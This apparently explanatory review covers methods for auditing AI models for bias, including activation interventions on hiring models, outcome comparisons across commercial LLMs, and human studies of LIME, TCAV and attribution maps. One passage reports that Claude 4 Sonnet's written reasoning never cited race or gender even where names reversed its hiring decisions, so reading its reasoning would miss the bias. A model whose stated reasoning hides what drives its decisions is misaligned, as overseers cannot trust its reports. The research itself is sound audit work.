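A TCAV score is based only on whether a tiny shift towards a concept would raise the class score. Karvonen and Marks instead made a change large enough to remove the whole difference between two groups' average activations, ran the rest of the network, and counted the resulting interviews. Their result is therefore in the same units as the harm. A concept that the network encodes but ignores could not produce this result, because neutralising it would not change the decisions.

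Swapping the names had already shown that names affect the decisions. The intervention adds evidence about why, which matters most when the clue is ambiguous. In another test, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This could reflect race, prestige or something else about the colleges. The researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges, and neutralising it greatly reduced the gap. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race.

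An intervention can also remove a gap between groups by breaking the model, for example by making it reject everyone. Karvonen and Marks therefore checked average acceptance rates in unbiased settings and found that they changed by no more than 1.8%. On a general knowledge test, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A cruder version of the method, which set the values along these directions to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

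The direction may still include more than race. If the names in the example texts also differed in social class, for instance, neutralising the direction would remove some information about class too. Neutralising a few unrelated directions would test whether the gap closes only when the race direction is neutralised. If the gap remained after the intervention, race could still be relevant, because a network can represent race in ways that a single direction does not capture.

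### Current commercial models

This kind of test requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot use it on models that companies offer only through an interface, though they can still measure outcomes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 language models' hiring decisions for men and women. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that significantly favoured men, accepted them 1.9 percentage points more often. Ten models favoured women, by between 0.2 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). For Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

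An auditor might also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks did this with Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. In the 63 CVs for which changing the name reversed the decision, the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. Reading the reasoning alone would therefore have missed the bias that the acceptance rates revealed, although later models may differ.

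### What an audit can establish without ground truth

Without ground truth, an auditor does not know how often a method raises false alarms, so cannot tell how likely a given warning is to be right. Suppose one in ten hiring models penalises women, and a method flags 80% of those models and 30% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 80 biased and 270 unbiased models, so only 23% of its warnings would be correct. Experiments with planted bias give some idea of these rates, but they may be quite different for another model or another kind of bias.

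An auditor can test a suspected bias directly by changing the input. If replacing a woman's name with a man's changes a rejection to an interview, the name influenced that decision, regardless of how the auditor came to suspect it. It is best to write down the expected result and choose new cases before running the test, because anyone who searches enough concepts, layers and groups will find a striking pattern somewhere.

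Direct tests can show that a feature influences a model's decisions, and records of applicants' groups and outcomes can show that one group fares worse. Auditors with access to the model's activations can also intervene on them to get evidence that the model is responding to race itself rather than to something else about a name or a college. Whether the influence is justified is a separate question, as with the Dutch speakers' better English.

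Researchers carried out all these audits, and none of the audits describes a regulator, lender or employer using one of the three methods to decide whether to deploy a model. Such a decision would often depend on finding no bias, which is the hardest result to support. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that a model can respond to every tested concept as expected and still be unfair. Even a direct test covers only the situations that the auditor tries. Mistral Small 24B would have passed an audit that used only the simple hiring request, because the 11-point gap appeared only when the request included a description of the company.

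## What people conclude when they read the explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail to expose a bias, because the reader may overlook the important feature, misjudge what it means or trust the model anyway. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments with people.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known success is the husky and wolf study. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

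The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

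| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations. This is a large effect, but no group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The two errors were clues to the snow, and 12 students had noticed it the first time, so a few more might have noticed it on a second look even without explanations.

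The study also could not measure false alarms, because every student judged the same bad classifier. A student who distrusts any model after seeing an explanation would have looked as perceptive as one who understood the explanation.

### Choosing and repairing text classifiers

People without training in machine learning also did well when they could compare two models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, one on the original posts and the other on posts from which they had removed many misleading words. The original version was more accurate on test posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Anyone who relied on the usual accuracy test would therefore have chosen the worse classifier.

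Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, who were good at identifying the better classifier, especially when SP-LIME had selected the posts. Guessing would have been right half the time, so this result depends less on a separate comparison group than the husky result does.

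In another experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten workers each produced a retrained classifier, five new workers revised each of those, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the religious web pages improved although the workers never saw those pages. Each final classifier took about 11 minutes of human work. With SP-LIME, workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half the workers agreed on 174 of these.

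Explanations look promising for exposing biases that involve obviously irrelevant words, since most people can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. It is harder to see that a college or ZIP code does not belong in a loan decision.

### Confident misreadings

Attribution maps did much worse in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. They chose two of their networks trained on captioned photographs, one with perfectly reliable captions and the other with useless ones, and asked each of 50 Mechanical Turk workers to judge one of the two. The maps came from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. For each method and each of the three classes, the worker saw four images with their maps. The worker then rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were in these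 ratings.

Workers identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 workers and six tasks each, the margin of error is at least six percentage points, so the result is compatible with the maps giving no useful information. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or thought the wrong one mattered more. When one method's maps conveyed the right concept, the other's did not.

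Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an employer could not improve an audit by keeping only the findings its reviewers felt sure about.

The workers' mistakes may be partly due to the maps. Clark and colleagues found that integrated gradients can highlight visually striking areas whether or not they carry information about the class, and a caption stands out from a photograph. Kim and colleagues contrast the workers' answers with TCAV's success on the same networks, but no participant had to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people read them more accurately than they read the maps.

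### Participants with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues showed people both kinds of explanation and compared them with a group that saw only predictions. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers explicitly told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

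Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence functions (which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction) or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings for clean networks and for networks that relied on a planted signal:

| What participants saw | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
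| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the methods. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV scores conclusively rejected it. They gave it a median rating of 2, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions.

The explanations had some effect on people who had not been warned. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than the clean one, while people who saw only predictions rated both models 4. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and an undecided reviewer may not stop a company from using the model. With influence functions, the clean model also got a 3, so the faulty model's low rating may reflect general caution.

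A one-point difference is also weak evidence here, because the faulty model got a higher rating than the clean one among people who were warned but saw no explanations. TCAV's two-point difference from the predictions-only group is more convincing.

TCAV may have done better because it gives each concept a name and a score. Someone who has heard about a suspicious hospital tag can look for the score labelled "tag", whereas with a map they have to work out what the highlighted pixels mean. TCAV loses this advantage if nobody thought to test the concept.

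### Why the husky study looks so much better

Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations have mostly succeeded when people already knew or suspected the signal, and that people struggle to find one they do not expect. The husky students had a lot of help noticing the snow. They knew about spurious correlations from their course, they saw two revealing errors, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Nearly half had named the snow before they saw any LIME explanations.

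But prior suspicion cannot be the whole reason. In the dog-breed experiment, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 whether or not they had received the warning.

The snow was also an unusually easy signal to recognise, because it was visible in the background and clearly not part of the animal. The classifier relied on it so heavily that an explanation could hardly highlight anything else. In Kim and colleagues' images, by contrast, a network could sensibly have used either the photograph or the caption, so people had to judge which mattered more.

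Participants also answered different questions. It is easier to name a feature that a model may be using than to decide whether the model is fit for use, because that decision requires weighing a suspicious explanation against many correct predictions. The later experiments also had stricter tests of success. Kim and colleagues compared answers with chance, and Adebayo and colleagues included clean models and people who saw no explanations. No experiment has varied all these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

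Better explanation methods would not solve the whole problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants found it hard to detect the mistakes of linear models that predicted house prices, even when they could see the coefficients, which describe exactly how a linear model works.

### Gender in plain sight and behind a college

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people recognise a proxy for gender. In the study, 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The application form listed the applicant's gender in one version and their college in the other, where the model penalised women's colleges.

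Each participant first judged ten applicants. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to it. The model was a logistic regression and the charts came directly from its weights, so unfaithful explanations cannot have caused any failure to detect the bias.

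The table shows how adding the chart changed participants' opinions and decisions. "Approved" means the participant predicted on-time repayment or accepted the model's prediction of it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Effect of adding the explanation | Gender listed | College listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the model was fair across genders, on the survey's scale | −0.89* | +0.11 |
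| Share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women approved | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men approved | −4 points | 0 points |

The explanations helped people notice the bias when gender was on the form, but not when the model penalised applicants from women's colleges. In both versions, the explanations led participants to make more biased decisions, approving fewer women even when they had become more aware of the bias.

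Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations can help people rationalise an unfair prediction, and participants' written reasons give this some support. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own impressions. With explanations, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after learning that the model was biased, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others resisted the bias and explicitly ignored gender.

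The explanations also made participants' decisions more accurate by the study's measure. The researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often, and following the bias therefore improved accuracy. A lender with similarly skewed records could conclude that explanations had improved its decisions even though they had made those decisions less fair.

### Does it help to tell people about the bias?

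After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had approved women at well below 80% of the rate for men, a common threshold for discrimination in the United States. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

Among participants who saw explanations in the college version, approvals of women rose by 7 points after the first disclosure alone and by 10 points after both. Approvals of men did not change significantly. Participants were also more likely to recognise that the model was unfair after both disclosures.

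This does not show that disclosure works better with explanations. Among people without explanations, the two disclosures together raised approvals of women by 8 points, almost as much as among people with them, but the group was smaller and the change was not statistically significant. Also, no group judged the second set of applicants without any disclosure, so practice may explain part of the increase.

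The ratio of women's to men's approval rates was not significantly better among people who had both explanations and disclosures than among people who had neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. A lender that already shows its staff attributions should therefore tell them about known biases and proxies, but adding explanations and disclosures together has not been shown to make decisions fairer.

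In the college version, participants who trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to consider the model unfair. The effects of explanations may also last. Goyal and colleagues cite a study of bids for rental housing in which explanations from a biased model led people to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model.

### Suspicion without better judgement

People can also react to an explanation that mentions gender without being able to tell which predictions are wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) studied people who predicted occupations from short biographies with help from an AI system. As Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when its explanations highlighted gender instead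 of words relevant to the job, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Schoeffer and colleagues found that when the highlighted words looked relevant, participants' reliance on the system reinforced errors in line with gender stereotypes. A gender proxy that sounds like a qualification could therefore be harder to notice than a word such as "she", even if the model uses both in the same way. An employer could also make reviewers less suspicious by removing explicit gender words while leaving the proxies in place.

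The same problem arises outside questions of fairness. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, concludes that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately and, in many studies, made reliance worse. Explanations can also make people feel more confident and consider the AI more useful without improving their decisions, so people's reports that an explanation helped them are poor evidence that it did.

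### Rating racial bias in individual predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations to judge how biased a particular prediction was. Six annotators examined 48 comments related to race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly as toxic or harmless. For each comment, they first gave their own opinion on its toxicity. They then saw three explanations of the model's prediction and rated each from 1 to 5, once for how easy it was to interpret and once for how strongly the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers compared the bias ratings with the measured individual unfairness:

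| Explanation | Correlation with measured unfairness | Average interpretability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input value. Its L2 version was the easiest method to interpret but one of the least helpful for judging bias. Attention was the hardest to interpret and one of the most helpful. An auditor who chose a method because reviewers found it clear could end up with one that is little help in judging bias.

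The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether the numbers have signs. Annotators judged bias slightly better without the signs, but the difference between the two correlations is too small to establish this with 48 comments. Four of the six annotators said the explanations without signs were more helpful. If each comment counts as one independent observation, even a correlation of 0.28 could easily arise by chance, so only the top three correlations are clearly above zero.

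These results probably overstate how well people would find an unknown bias, because all the comments concerned race and the annotators knew they were looking for racial bias. No group rated the predictions without explanations, so some of the correlation could come from the comments themselves, since a reader may be able to guess which comments would sound different with another group's name in them. The study included neither LIME nor integrated gradients.

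### Showing people a measure of bias instead

Another approach is to show people a direct estimate of the model's bias, so they do not have to infer it from a list of features. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a visual display of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers matched the criminal histories across race and sex, so differences in those records could not explain any difference in how participants treated the groups.

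Participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were balanced across groups, so participants could have become fairer just by following them. The reduction in sex bias fits this explanation, because the display concerned only ethnicity. Comparing the same kind of recommendations with and without the display is more informative, and it showed only a marginal improvement in fairness.

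The bias figures in the display were randomly generated, half of them high and half low. The experiment therefore tested how people react to a statement about bias, but could not show whether an accurate figure would help them correct a biased model.
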